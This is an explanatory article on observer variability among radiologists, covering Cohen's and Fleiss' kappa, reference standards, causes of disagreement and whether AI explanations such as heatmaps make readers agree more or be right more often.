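# Can explainable AI reduce disagreement among expert radiologists?

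## How medical images are read and how agreement is measured

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images such as X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans. Two experienced radiologists can reach different conclusions from the same image, and either of them may reach a different conclusion when rereading it a month later. Researchers call these differences observer variability. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 35 artificial intelligence (AI) devices for chest X-rays alone, according to *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026). Many AI programs give only a conclusion. Explainable AI refers to methods that add some account of why the program reached it, such as a written argument or a coloured overlay on the part of the image that counted most. The hope is that radiologists who see the same reasons will agree more. However, a group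 can also agree on a wrong conclusion, so agreement and correctness need to be measured separately.

### From search to report

Suppose a doctor orders a chest X-ray to check whether a patient with a fever and a cough has pneumonia. The radiologist starts to form an opinion before any deliberate search. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016), a review of eye-tracking research, describes a 1978 model that splits the reading into phases. The radiologist first glances at the whole image and compares it with a mental map of normal anatomy. Their eyes then scan the image, resting on places that look wrong. Finally, they make a decision about each of these places while their gaze stays on it or keeps returning. The first glance is informative, since experts in several experiments could pick out abnormal images in about a quarter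 of a second. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022) found that viewing chest X-rays for longer still improves on the first glance.

To record the slower part of the process, Sharma and colleagues had 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries speak their reasoning aloud while tracing with the cursor the areas they were considering. They instructed readers to check the technical quality of the film (such as whether the patient was rotated or had breathed in fully), locate any tubes and devices, describe what was abnormal and what was normal, voice doubts, settle on findings and a diagnosis, compare with earlier films, and recommend follow-up. These steps give a fair picture of a thorough reading. Readers most often began near the top centre of the chest, then followed different paths. On a grid of 16 zones, about a third of the readings covered only about six zones and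 another third covered nearly twelve, so two people who read the same film may not have examined the same parts of it.

Suppose our radiologist sees a white patch low in the right lung. The radiologist could describe it with several terms, each more specific than the last. "Opacity" means only that something there blocks X-rays. "Consolidation" means that fluid or other material has filled the air spaces. "Pneumonia" means infection. Dark branching lines inside the patch, called an air bronchogram, are airways that still hold air, and they would support consolidation. *Chest imaging using signs, symbols, and naturalistic images*, a practical guide, lists pneumonia, oedema (fluid from a failing heart or injured lungs), infarction and haemorrhage among the possible causes of this sign. To choose between them, the radiologist needs to know whether the patient has a fever or a cough, how large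 the heart is and perhaps what last week's film showed.

The written report separates these levels. The format in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* has separate headings for the findings and the impression, meaning the conclusion or diagnosis. The impression should name a specific diagnosis when possible, list alternatives (a differential diagnosis) when appropriate, and suggest further tests that could settle the diagnosis.

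Readers can disagree at any of these steps. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) sorts the causes of disagreement over chest X-rays into detection (one reader never noticed a patch), thresholding (both noticed a faint density, but only one thought it real or important) and classification (both accepted the finding, but one called it infection and the other oedema). Marking the patch on the image would help a reader who had overlooked it, but it would help much less when both readers see it and classify it differently.

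### Between readers and within one reader

Variability between readers is the difference between two people's answers for one image. Variability within a reader is the difference between one person's answers on separate occasions. A study of tuberculosis screening, *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (2024), had room for both. Two radiologists each read every X-ray twice, once as the digital original and once as a smartphone photograph of the film, in random order and without knowing which images belonged together. If all four readings matched, that settled the label. Otherwise a third radiologist read the pair. A film could therefore become disputed because the two radiologists differed, or because one of them gave two answers. (A photograph is a poorer image than the original, so some of the second kind of difference may come from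 the camera.)

Disagreement between readers can come from each reader's own inconsistency. If two readers share the same standard for pneumonia but each departs from it through inattention on one film in ten, independently of the other, they will disagree on 18% of films. Each would also contradict their own earlier reading on 18% of films. If two readers disagree with each other much more often than each disagrees with themselves, they probably hold different standards. Researchers need more than one reading per person to distinguish different standards from inattention.

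### Agreement beyond chance

The most obvious measure of agreement, the share of films on which two readers give the same answer, overstates their agreement because it includes matches that happen by chance. Two people tossing coins will match on about half the tosses, and two radiologists who each label a random 5% of films positive will match on about 90%.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, set out the calculation for a yes-or-no question. Observed agreement is the share of cases with matching answers. Chance agreement is what the same two readers would reach if each kept their own rate of positive answers but scattered them at random: multiply the two positive rates, multiply the two negative rates, and add the products.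 Whatever the readers achieve above that level is observed agreement minus chance agreement, and the most they could have achieved above it is 1 minus chance agreement. Kappa is the one divided by the other:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that.

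Suppose two radiologists read 200 films for pneumonia and disagree on 20, with each reporting pneumonia on ten films that the other reads as negative. Their raw agreement is 90%. Their kappa also depends on how many of the other 180 films they both read as positive and how many they both read as negative.

| | Pneumonia rare | Pneumonia common |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers positive | 10 | 90 |
| Both readers negative | 170 | 90 |
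| Readers disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Each reader's positive rate | 10% | 50% |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82 | 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

The same effect occurs in real data. Kowalska and colleagues describe two veterinary ophthalmologists who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs for fitness to breed. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but both said "no" to only one, and kappa was 0.18. Redistributing the 53 agreed eyes almost evenly between "yes" and "no", with the seven disagreements unchanged, raised kappa to 0.77. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023), a review of 79 studies, includes a more extreme case in which two observers measuring a knee tendon with ultrasound agreed 90% of the time but had a kappa of −0.05.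 The readers in the 200-film example would get the same two figures if they never called the same film positive.

The low values are partly a quirk of the formula, but they also reflect real disagreement about which films show pneumonia. In the first column of the table, each reader reports pneumonia on 20 films, and the other reader agrees on only ten of them. In the second column, the other reader agrees on 90 out of 100. The 170 easy negatives in the first column raise raw agreement and hide how poorly the readers agree about pneumonia. Kowalska and colleagues therefore recommend reporting positive and negative agreement separately. In the example with rare pneumonia, positive agreement is 50% and negative agreement is 94%.

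Kappas from two studies are comparable only if the findings were about equally common in both sets of films. Researchers often include extra abnormal images to have enough of them (Duggan and colleagues chose 500 probable abnormals out of 1,100), and a kappa from such a set may not hold in a clinic where most films are normal. Even a before-and-after comparison on the same films can mislead. If AI advice led both readers to call pneumonia on ten films that both had called negative, kappa in the first column would rise from 0.44 to 0.61, even though the readers still disagreed on 20 films.

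Kappa also doesn't show the direction of disagreement. If the first reader had been the one to call pneumonia on all 20 disputed films, kappa would have been 0.46, almost the same as with the even split, even though only the one-sided pattern suggests that the first reader has a lower threshold.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two readers. Observed agreement is the share of reader pairs who match on each film, averaged over all films. If four of six readers answer "pneumonia" and two do not, 7 of the 15 pairs match. Chance agreement is calculated by pooling all the readers' answers, squaring the share that falls in each category and adding the squares. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) describes this pooling and warns that Fleiss' kappa also depends on prevalence. Because the method does not track individual readers, different people can read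 different films. Sharma and colleagues applied a version of it to images with 2 to 36 readings each.

Papers commonly describe kappa values in words. *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI* (Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual bands: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" from 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" from 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. The statisticians Landis and Koch devised these bands for a single example and called them arbitrary, as Quinn and colleagues point out. Labels also vary between scales, so the dogs' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on this one but "poor" on another. The bands don't take clinical consequences into account, and "moderate" agreement may be tolerable for an enlarged heart but alarming for a collapsed lung.

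### What counts as the right answer

Two readers who make all the same mistakes have a kappa of 1. To find out who is right, researchers need a reference standard, the answer they count as correct. They usually take it from a later test, a panel discussion or a vote.

For a chest X-ray, the later test is often a CT scan, which shows the chest in cross-section without overlapping structures. CT is the strongest of these options because it adds information that the X-ray readers did not have. But judging those readers against CT may be unfair, because some abnormalities on CT leave no trace on the X-ray. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), local teams therefore judged, for every abnormality on CT, whether a reader could reasonably have seen it on the X-ray. The reference standard still depended on human judgement, both in those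 decisions and in reading the CT.

In a panel discussion, several experts read the image and discuss their differences. Duggan and colleagues tested how reproducible the results are. Two separate panels, each with three radiologists per film, labelled the same X-rays, first independently and then through rounds of anonymous written comments. Two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements within a panel, but the two panels still did not converge on the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, also equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For lung oedema, it was 0.23 between individual readers, 0.30 between the panels' majority votes and 0.44 between the panels after discussion. For lung nodules, discussion made agreement between the panels slightly worse. On one film, the panels reached opposite conclusions about a collapsed lung after discussion.

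Some panels also exclude hard cases. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026), three senior radiologists discussed disputed scans, including those where only the AI disagreed, and the investigators excluded scans that still lacked a confident consensus. This allows a clean test of accuracy on clear cases, but it removes much of what a study of disagreement would examine.

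A majority vote is the easiest reference standard to produce. Several readers answer independently, and the most common answer becomes the label. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (2024) used the majority vote of three chest radiologists, who saw no CT or follow-up images. Under this standard, a lone dissenter is counted as wrong even if a biopsy would have proved them right. It also makes agreement and accuracy hard to separate, because anything that moves readers towards the typical expert opinion will count as an improvement in accuracy.

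### Kinds of explanation

An AI's advice is its conclusion about an image, and an explanation is anything shown with that advice that is meant to convey the reasons for it. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026), the most common form in radiology is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. Some programs draw a box around each suspected abnormality and label it. VinDr-CXR, described in *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), does this for 14 kinds of finding. Neural-symbolic methods combine a neural network with explicit logical rules, such as "consolidation with fever and a normal-sized heart suggests pneumonia". A concept model first predicts named clinical signs and then derives the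 diagnosis from them. Models that handle both images and language can write out their reasoning as text.

An explanation in any form can be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the program reached its output, or consensus-matching, meaning that it gives the signs or reasons most experts would give. Durak and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between faithfulness and what they call plausibility. In one of their examples, some programs for detecting pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung, relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. A heatmap that highlighted the drain would be faithful, but any radiologist would reject it. A heatmap for the same program that highlighted the edge of the collapsed lung would look right but would not show what the program had used. Durak and colleagues consider the second case more worrying because nobody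 can distinguish it from a faithful explanation by looking. Researchers have to test the program itself to check faithfulness, and ask experts to check for a consensus match.

### Agreement, correctness and cause

If a hospital gives its radiologists an AI program with heatmaps and their kappa for pneumonia rises, they agree more, subject to the cautions about prevalence, but they are not necessarily right more often. Suppose one radiologist had read a film as pneumonia and another as oedema. With the program, both may follow the AI and write "oedema". If laboratory tests later confirm a bacterial infection, agreement has risen but accuracy has fallen. Pham and colleagues' experiment with six radiologists studied agreement and set no reference standard for its 400 films, so it could not have detected a fall in accuracy like this.

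The rise in kappa also would not show that the heatmaps contributed to it. The radiologists saw the AI's advice and explanation together, and shared advice can move readers towards the same answer even without an explanation. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment needs an advice-only arm, in which readers see the same AI conclusions on the same films without the heatmaps.

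## How much expert readers disagree, and why

How much radiologists agree depends mostly on what they are looking for. CheXthought (April 2026), the largest body of evidence, contains 103,592 spoken readings of 50,312 chest X-rays, so most films had only two readers. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement on 14 labels in 22,712 of the films using Fleiss' kappa. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax, 0.90 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.89 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but 0.71 for oedema, 0.61 for consolidation, 0.44 for lung opacity and only 0.30 for pneumonia.

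A label counted as present only if the reader named it, which makes the lowest figures hard to interpret. Suppose one reader calls a white patch "infiltrate", which Sharma and colleagues filed under lung opacity, and another calls the same patch "pneumonia". They would count as disagreeing on two labels, lung opacity and pneumonia, although both saw the patch and may have much the same idea of what it is.

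Experience affected agreement less than the type of finding did. Kappa across the 14 labels was 0.68 among the most junior trainees and 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists, with the other groups in between. The qualified radiologists matched the hospital's original report 61.4% of the time, the lowest rate of any group.

The readings were also not fully independent. The software let readers open the original report about two minutes into each film, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes, so the report became available in at least half the readings. Two readers who consulted the same report would tend to agree. But copying can't fully explain their agreement about pneumothorax, because readers named one in only 55.4% of the readings where the original report had one, and they agreed with each other far more than with the report.

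Readers of the same film also explained it differently. The areas that two readers traced with the cursor overlapped by 60% on average, measured as the shared area divided by the total area either reader traced. Their spoken reasoning had an average similarity of 0.35 on a measure that compares meaning rather than exact words. Some of that gap is style, such as the order in which people mention things. Still, a program meant to give a single expert explanation of a film would have to choose among several.

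### Why the same paper also reports 31.8% disagreement

Sharma and colleagues reported a disagreement rate of 31.8% between human readers on a test set of 300 CheXthought images. Of the nine labels they list, pneumothorax had the highest disagreement rate, at 37.6%, even though it also had the highest kappa.

These two pneumothorax figures can't describe the same films in the same way. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives:

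disagreement = (1 − kappa) × (1 − chance agreement)

For a yes-or-no question, chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa is at least 0.5, so a kappa of 0.92 means that at most 0.08 × 0.5, or 4%, of reader pairs disagreed. The true figure must have been lower, at about 0.3%, because readers named pneumothorax in fewer than 2% of all readings, which raises chance agreement to about 0.97.

Different methods of calculation could explain part of the gap. Kappa covers every film, including the great majority on which no reader mentioned a pneumothorax. The 31.8% is based on the share of readers who disagreed about each finding on each image, and may exclude films where no reader named the finding. With two readers per film, excluding those films would raise the pneumothorax figure to about 15%, still far below 37.6%. The test films were probably harder to agree on than the rest, though Sharma and colleagues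 describe them only as held out from training. Quoting 31.8% as the rate at which radiologists disagree about an ordinary chest X-ray would be a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to predict these disagreement rates from the image alone. If it worked, a hospital could send the films most likely to divide its radiologists for a second reading. The model's average prediction was 36.0%, fairly close to the observed 31.8%, but it was poor at predicting which findings readers would disagree about most. It predicted the most disagreement over whether a film was normal (39.2%), where readers disagreed least (26.4%). Across the nine labels, its predictions were off by an average of 6.1 percentage points, while guessing 36% for every label would have been off by only 4.5. These figures are also averages by finding, and a hospital would need to know which individual films radiologists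 are likely to disagree about.

The model was better at predicting where AI systems would differ from human readers, coming within five points for six of the nine labels. The systems were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, all since overtaken by newer models. Overall, they disagreed with human readers at a rate of 32.3% and with each other at 33.8%, both close to the human rate. The similarity disappears for individual labels:

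| Label | Human readers with each other | AI with human readers | AI systems with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal film | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |

The human figures come from the 300 CheXthought images and the AI figures from 604 images in two other collections, so small differences mean little, but the gap in the first row is large. The three AI systems mostly agreed with each other about which films were normal but often disagreed with the radiologists. A hospital that checked one AI system against another would have missed their disagreement with the radiologists.

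### Five radiologists on the same film

When only two radiologists read each X-ray and they disagree, it is hard to tell whether radiologists in general are divided or one reader made a mistake. The test set of CheXpert, an older collection from Stanford, is more useful because five radiologists independently labelled each of its 500 X-rays. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these X-rays by how the five voted. The counts and the first column of kappas below are calculated from the shares reported in that paper.

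| Finding | Majority said present | All five said present | Kappa, five readers | Kappa, CheXthought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 261 films | 158 films | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Lung opacity | 264 films | 142 films | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Atelectasis | 153 films | 32 films | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 films | 6 films | 0.25 | 0.89 |

A majority vote among five radiologists would label 151 films as showing cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but all five saw it on only six of those films. On 72 of the 151, two of the five said it was absent.

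Cardiomegaly has one of the highest kappas in CheXthought but the lowest in this table. The two datasets contain different films, and the CheXpert readers had to give an answer on every finding, while the CheXthought readers spoke freely and could look at the report. The lower kappa is probably the better guide to agreement among radiologists reading alone. Heart size varies by degree, and many hearts are close to the cutoff for cardiomegaly.

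Elangovan and colleagues also looked at three other radiologists who had read the same films. These three matched the first five's majority reading on cardiomegaly 66% of the time when the five had split three to two, 79% when they had split four to one, and 98% when they had been unanimous. Films that divided one group of experts also divided the other. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the film or the question rather than from which radiologist read it.

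Disagreement also makes it harder for a test to separate good readers from poor ones. On the 50 films where the five readers split three to two over medical devices, Google's Gemini 3 matched the majority 62% of the time and the three radiologists 67%. On the 345 unanimous films, the figures were 72% and 98%. A test made up only of the disputed films would have made Gemini 3 look almost as good as the radiologists.

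Specialists in chest imaging disagree about some of the same things. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), 17 of them checked labels on 1,000 films, with three specialists to a film. Kappa was above 0.7 for nine findings but 0.48 for airspace opacity, the white patches seen in consolidation and similar conditions. These figures probably overstate agreement, because each specialist was compared with a majority that included their own vote, and all three started from the same AI-suggested labels.

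Doctors also disagree when they read screening mammograms. In one national programme, two doctors read each mammogram independently and a third opinion settled any disagreement. Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed about 200,000 of these mammograms, all read without AI, and their figures imply that the two doctors disagreed on roughly 9%. That rate looks low partly because most screening mammograms are normal.

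### Checking finished reports

Radiologists also disagree about whether a colleague's report contains a mistake. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists at the Mayo Clinic reviewed reports on 600 chest X-ray examinations, with three reviewers for each. Every examination had its original report and a draft by an AI model called MAIRA-X. The reviewers corrected sentences, added anything missing and rated each report as acceptable, containing only minor errors, or containing an error that could affect the patient's care. They were told to ignore style.

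Three reviewers checked the original reports and AI drafts, and more than 80% of the errors they flagged were each flagged by only one of them. At least two reviewers agreed on 14.6% of the corrections to the original reports and 20.0% of those to the AI drafts. These percentages overstate agreement, because two reviewers who changed the same sentence counted as agreeing even if they changed it in different ways. On one examination, two reviewers corrected the position of the same catheter tip but gave different locations. On another, one reviewer flagged a minor error, one flagged a serious omission, and one found nothing wrong. Agreement on the overall scores was 0.44 on Kendall's W, which is 1 when all reviewers rank the reports identically.

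The three most senior reviewers then re-examined every case in which anyone had flagged a serious error, and decided by majority. The share of original reports judged to have a serious error fell from 3.0% to 1.2%, and the share of AI drafts fell from 4.6% to 3.1%. A single reviewer's objection is therefore weak evidence that a report is wrong, though one careful reader may notice something that two others overlooked.

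### What causes the disagreement

The evidence includes disagreements caused by the differences in detection, classification and thresholding that Duggan and colleagues described, and by several other factors. An AI's explanation would help with only some of these causes.

The simplest cause of disagreement is that some readers miss an abnormality. *Cone Beam CT Features and Oral Radiologist's Decision-making of Arrested Pneumatization*, a study of how dental radiologists judge a harmless variant of the skull, repeats a common estimate that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are failures to notice an abnormality and the rest are misreadings of something they did notice. In CheXthought, readers whose cursor covered nearly 12 of the 16 zones of the chest matched the original report 78.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for those who covered about six. The wider search may not have caused the better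 result, since readers who find more also have more to trace. A box or heatmap in the right place could help readers notice what they would otherwise miss.

Radiologists also disagree about how to classify what they see. *Can metaphyseal variations in the distal femurs and proximal tibias be distinguished* tested whether radiologists could tell normal variation in growing bone from a kind of small fracture near the end of a young child's leg bone that can be a sign of abuse. Among seven radiologists who were at least moderately confident in their answers, accuracy ranged from 65% to 94%. The four who specialised in children averaged 84%, and the three who mainly read adult images averaged 75%. An explanation that named the features separating a fracture from a normal variant might help more than a heatmap, particularly for radiologists who see few children.

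Readers can also apply different thresholds. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* (van Assen, Zandehshahvar and colleagues, 2022), six chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, graded 1,208 X-rays of COVID-19 patients as normal, mild, moderate or severe. Written definitions set mild at less than 25% of the worse lung affected and severe at more than 50%. All six gave the same grade on only 18% of the X-rays. Most differences were of a single grade, and the middle of the scale was the hardest to agree on. Of the 305 X-rays with a typical grade of moderate, all six agreed on 13.

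Two of these radiologists tended to grade higher than the others and two lower, which suggests they use different thresholds. But when one of the six graded every film again four months later, the second grade matched the first on only 69% of films. van Assen and colleagues also measured agreement with a rank correlation, which was 0.77 between that reader's two attempts and 0.67 to 0.78 between different readers, so by this measure readers agreed with each other about as well as one reader agreed with their own earlier grades. However, a rank correlation compares only the order in which readers place the films, so it is poor at detecting different thresholds. A reader who consistently graded one step higher than a colleague could still have a high correlation with them.

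Later work found the same difficulty with a more detailed scale. In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score* (Jensen, Marandi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists divided the lungs on 86 COVID-19 films into 12 zones and scored each from 0 to 3. Their kappa was 0.48, and the more experienced readers tended to give higher scores. Readers also differ on what counts as serious. Among the Mayo Clinic reviewers, trainees were more likely than senior colleagues to call an error significant. If an AI reported that 38% of the lung was affected, readers would at least have a common number to apply the limits to, whereas with a heatmap they would still have to estimate the percentage themselves.

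Some disagreement is only about words. CheXthought's lowest kappa, 0.23, was for "pleural other", a catch-all for thickening, scarring and other changes in the lining of the lungs. Readers usually named the specific change instead of using the umbrella term. Rib and other fractures, which were also rare but easy to define, had a kappa of 0.70. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unclear labels caused more of the disagreement in their data than the rarity of findings did. This is compatible with the estimate that most errors are failures to notice something, because two readers can use different words without either being wrong. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with their form. Their specialists did not consistently distinguish "agree mostly" from "disagree", so the researchers had to merge the two answers. An agreed list of terms would address the problem more directly than an AI explanation,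 although an explanation that names the underlying signs could show two readers that they had meant the same thing.

Missing information about the patient is another cause of disagreement, but the evidence that supplying it brings readers together is weak. CheXthought readers who mentioned the patient's history or earlier films matched the original report more often, most clearly for pneumothorax, where the difference was 16 percentage points. Those readers may have had easier films, so Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same image who did and did not mention the context. Mentioning it went with a better match on 29.4% of images, a worse one on 26.7% and no difference on the rest, for an average gain of 1.4 points. Because readers chose whether to mention the context, and the original report is an imperfect standard, this comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if a hospital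 withheld the history. It does suggest that context can mislead as well as help. An explanation that a program derives from the image alone can't include the patient's temperature or blood test results, though a rule that includes fever might remind the reader to check for one.

Readers are less sure when the image is poor. CheXthought readers used words such as "likely" or "cannot exclude" in 84.1% of readings of technically poor films and 44.2% of readings of good ones. These figures measure doubt rather than disagreement, and the two groups of films may also have differed in how ill the patients were. An explanation cannot recover detail missing from a film, but an AI could usefully warn that the film is too blurred to support a conclusion. When Sharma and colleagues blurred test images on purpose, MedGemma 1.5's answers mentioned the poor quality in only 20% of cases, while those of three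 other models mentioned it every time.

Finally, even a sharp image may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. Pneumonia and oedema can look alike on an X-ray, and a heart can be so close to the usual size limit that it is reasonable to call it either normal or enlarged. Many of the films on which five CheXpert readers split three to two are probably of this kind. For such films, an AI's explanation could give the evidence for each possibility and identify the test that would decide between them. It could also persuade all five readers to give the same answer, which would raise kappa without making the diagnosis more certain.

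Readers don't always recognise a difficult film. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"; גואטה, 2026), an August 2026 article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in the journal *Radiology* led by Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and Rambam hospital and Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion. The study asked 28 radiologists and 50 other doctors, including orthopaedic surgeons and paediatricians, to decide whether bone X-rays showed a tumour or normal bone. On the hardest films, only about 37% of the answers were correct, though the doctors' average confidence was still about 80%. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Most of the answers on those films therefore agreed with each other but were wrong. The figures combine radiologists with doctors who read far fewer X-rays, and they come from bone X-rays rather than chest X-rays.

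## How advice and explanations could change disagreement in theory

Showing several radiologists the same AI conclusion will usually bring their answers closer together, whether or not the conclusion is right. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why, though real radiologists will not follow it exactly.

Before seeing any advice, each reader has an estimate, x, of the probability that a film shows pneumonia. The AI gives its own probability, a, and the reader moves part of the way towards it:

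new estimate = x + w(a − x)

Here w is the weight the reader gives the advice. A reader with w = 0 ignores the AI, and a reader with w = 1 adopts its estimate. Suppose three radiologists initially estimate the probability of pneumonia at 30%, 55% and 70%, and each reports pneumonia if their estimate is above 50%.

| | Estimates | Range | Readers reporting pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 30, 55, 70 | 40 | 2 of 3 |
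| Advice of 80, all with w = 0.5 | 55, 67.5, 75 | 20 | 3 of 3 |
| Advice of 10, all with w = 0.5 | 20, 32.5, 40 | 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Advice of 80, all with w = 0.3 | 45, 62.5, 73 | 28 | 2 of 3 |
| Advice of 80, first reader ignores it, others w = 0.5 | 30, 67.5, 75 | 45 | 2 of 3 |

When all readers give the AI's figure, a, the same weight, w, the gap between any two readers' estimates shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, whatever the value of a. With a weight of 0.5, for example, the range of estimates halves whether the AI's figure is 80% or 10%. The amount of convergence therefore does not show whether the advice was right.

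The split panel also becomes unanimous, for pneumonia after advice of 80% and against it after advice of 10%. If the patient has pneumonia, the advice of 10% reduces the number of correct readers from two to none.

Estimates can converge without changing anyone's answer, as they do here with a weight of 0.3. Advice can even split a panel that had agreed. Three readers at 30%, 40% and 45% would all say no, but advice of 80% with a weight of 0.3 would move them to 45%, 52% and 55.5%.

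Readers are unlikely to all give the AI's advice the same weight. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) reviews evidence that experts differ in how readily they accept advice that contradicts them. This depends on the confidence the AI reports and on their own confidence, which may be misplaced. If the reader at 30% is very sure and ignores the AI while the other two move halfway to its estimate, the range grows from 40 points to 45.

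Readers may also use different cut-offs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while no biopsy is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1, so the doctor should order the biopsy when the probability of disease is higher than that amount. Two doctors who both put the probability at 55% will still disagree if one values no biopsy at 0.5 and the other at 0.6. A more accurate AI estimate would not settle their disagreement if it still fell between 50% and 60%.

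### Two ways an explanation could act

An explanation could change w by making a reader trust the advice more or less. It could also change x by drawing attention to evidence in the image that the reader had missed.

Guo and colleagues prove a result that helps to separate these possibilities. They consider an ideal reader who knows exactly how the images relate to the disease and always makes the best decision. A program computes its explanation from its input and its own output, so the explanation contains no information beyond those two. An ideal reader who already has both does just as well without it. If the reader has everything the AI used, the AI's conclusion adds nothing either. Radiologists are not ideal readers, so the proof does not mean that explanations are useless to them. It means that any benefit has to come from helping them use information that they already had but failed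 to extract. (If the AI also used earlier films that the radiologist never opened, its advice could carry new information.)

To estimate how much a reader could gain from the patient's data, Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy example to hospital records and chest X-rays, with the value of doing nothing set at 0.5. An ideal reader who used the data scored about 0.12 higher than one who made the same decision for every patient, a gain of roughly 25%. They also calculated how much the ideal reader could learn from an explanation alone. Similar past cases were more informative than scores showing which parts of the input had influenced the AI, but both were far less informative than the patient's data, so a radiologist would still have to read the X-ray.

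Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that a useful explanation must let a person check the AI's advice more easily than they could solve the problem themselves. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or search the maze, but if the AI draws the route, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a box around a small nodule could let a radiologist who had overlooked it check the AI's finding, but a heatmap that shows only which regions influenced the AI may give them nothing to check.

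Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. This pattern fits the theory, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed checking, and the five results where they did involved mazes and question answering rather than medicine.

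The two ways an explanation can act have different consequences when the advice is wrong. Suppose the AI says 80% but the patient has no pneumonia. If an explanation makes all three readers trust the AI more, raising w from 0.5 to 0.8, they end at 70%, 75% and 78%. The range shrinks to 8 points, and all three become more confident in the wrong answer. If the explanation instead directs them to a shadow they can recognise as a fold of skin, they may give the advice no weight and stay at 30%, 55% and 70%. They would disagree more than with the advice alone, but the reader at 30% would still be right.

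An explanation could bring readers into agreement by making them trust the AI more or by helping them notice evidence they had missed. Both have this effect when the AI's advice is right, so an experiment needs some wrong advice to tell them apart. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which online workers received both right and wrong advice. On beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to improve people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if explanations increased trust. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

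Checking an explanation can also fail to reveal that the advice is wrong. Fok and Weld describe advice that is wrong for a plausible reason. For example, an AI might correctly mark a white patch but call it pneumonia when it is oedema, and a reader who checks the mark will find a real patch. Fok and Weld's maze example suggests a remedy. To judge which of three exits is nearest, a person needs to compare the shortest routes to all three. The equivalent for the white patch would be to show the evidence for both pneumonia and oedema.

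An AI can also be right for the wrong reason. If it diagnoses lung cancer on a CT scan but highlights something outside the lung, the radiologist has good grounds to distrust the AI. But the patient may still have cancer, so the radiologist has to read the scan from the beginning.

### When the majority is right

An explanation that gives the reasons most experts would give is helpful if most experts are right. Suppose three readers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

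probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent readers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. On hard images, each might be right only 40% of the time, and the majority would then be right just 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single reader. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. In the bone X-ray study, doctors' accuracy was this low on the hardest films, where they were right only about 37% of the time.

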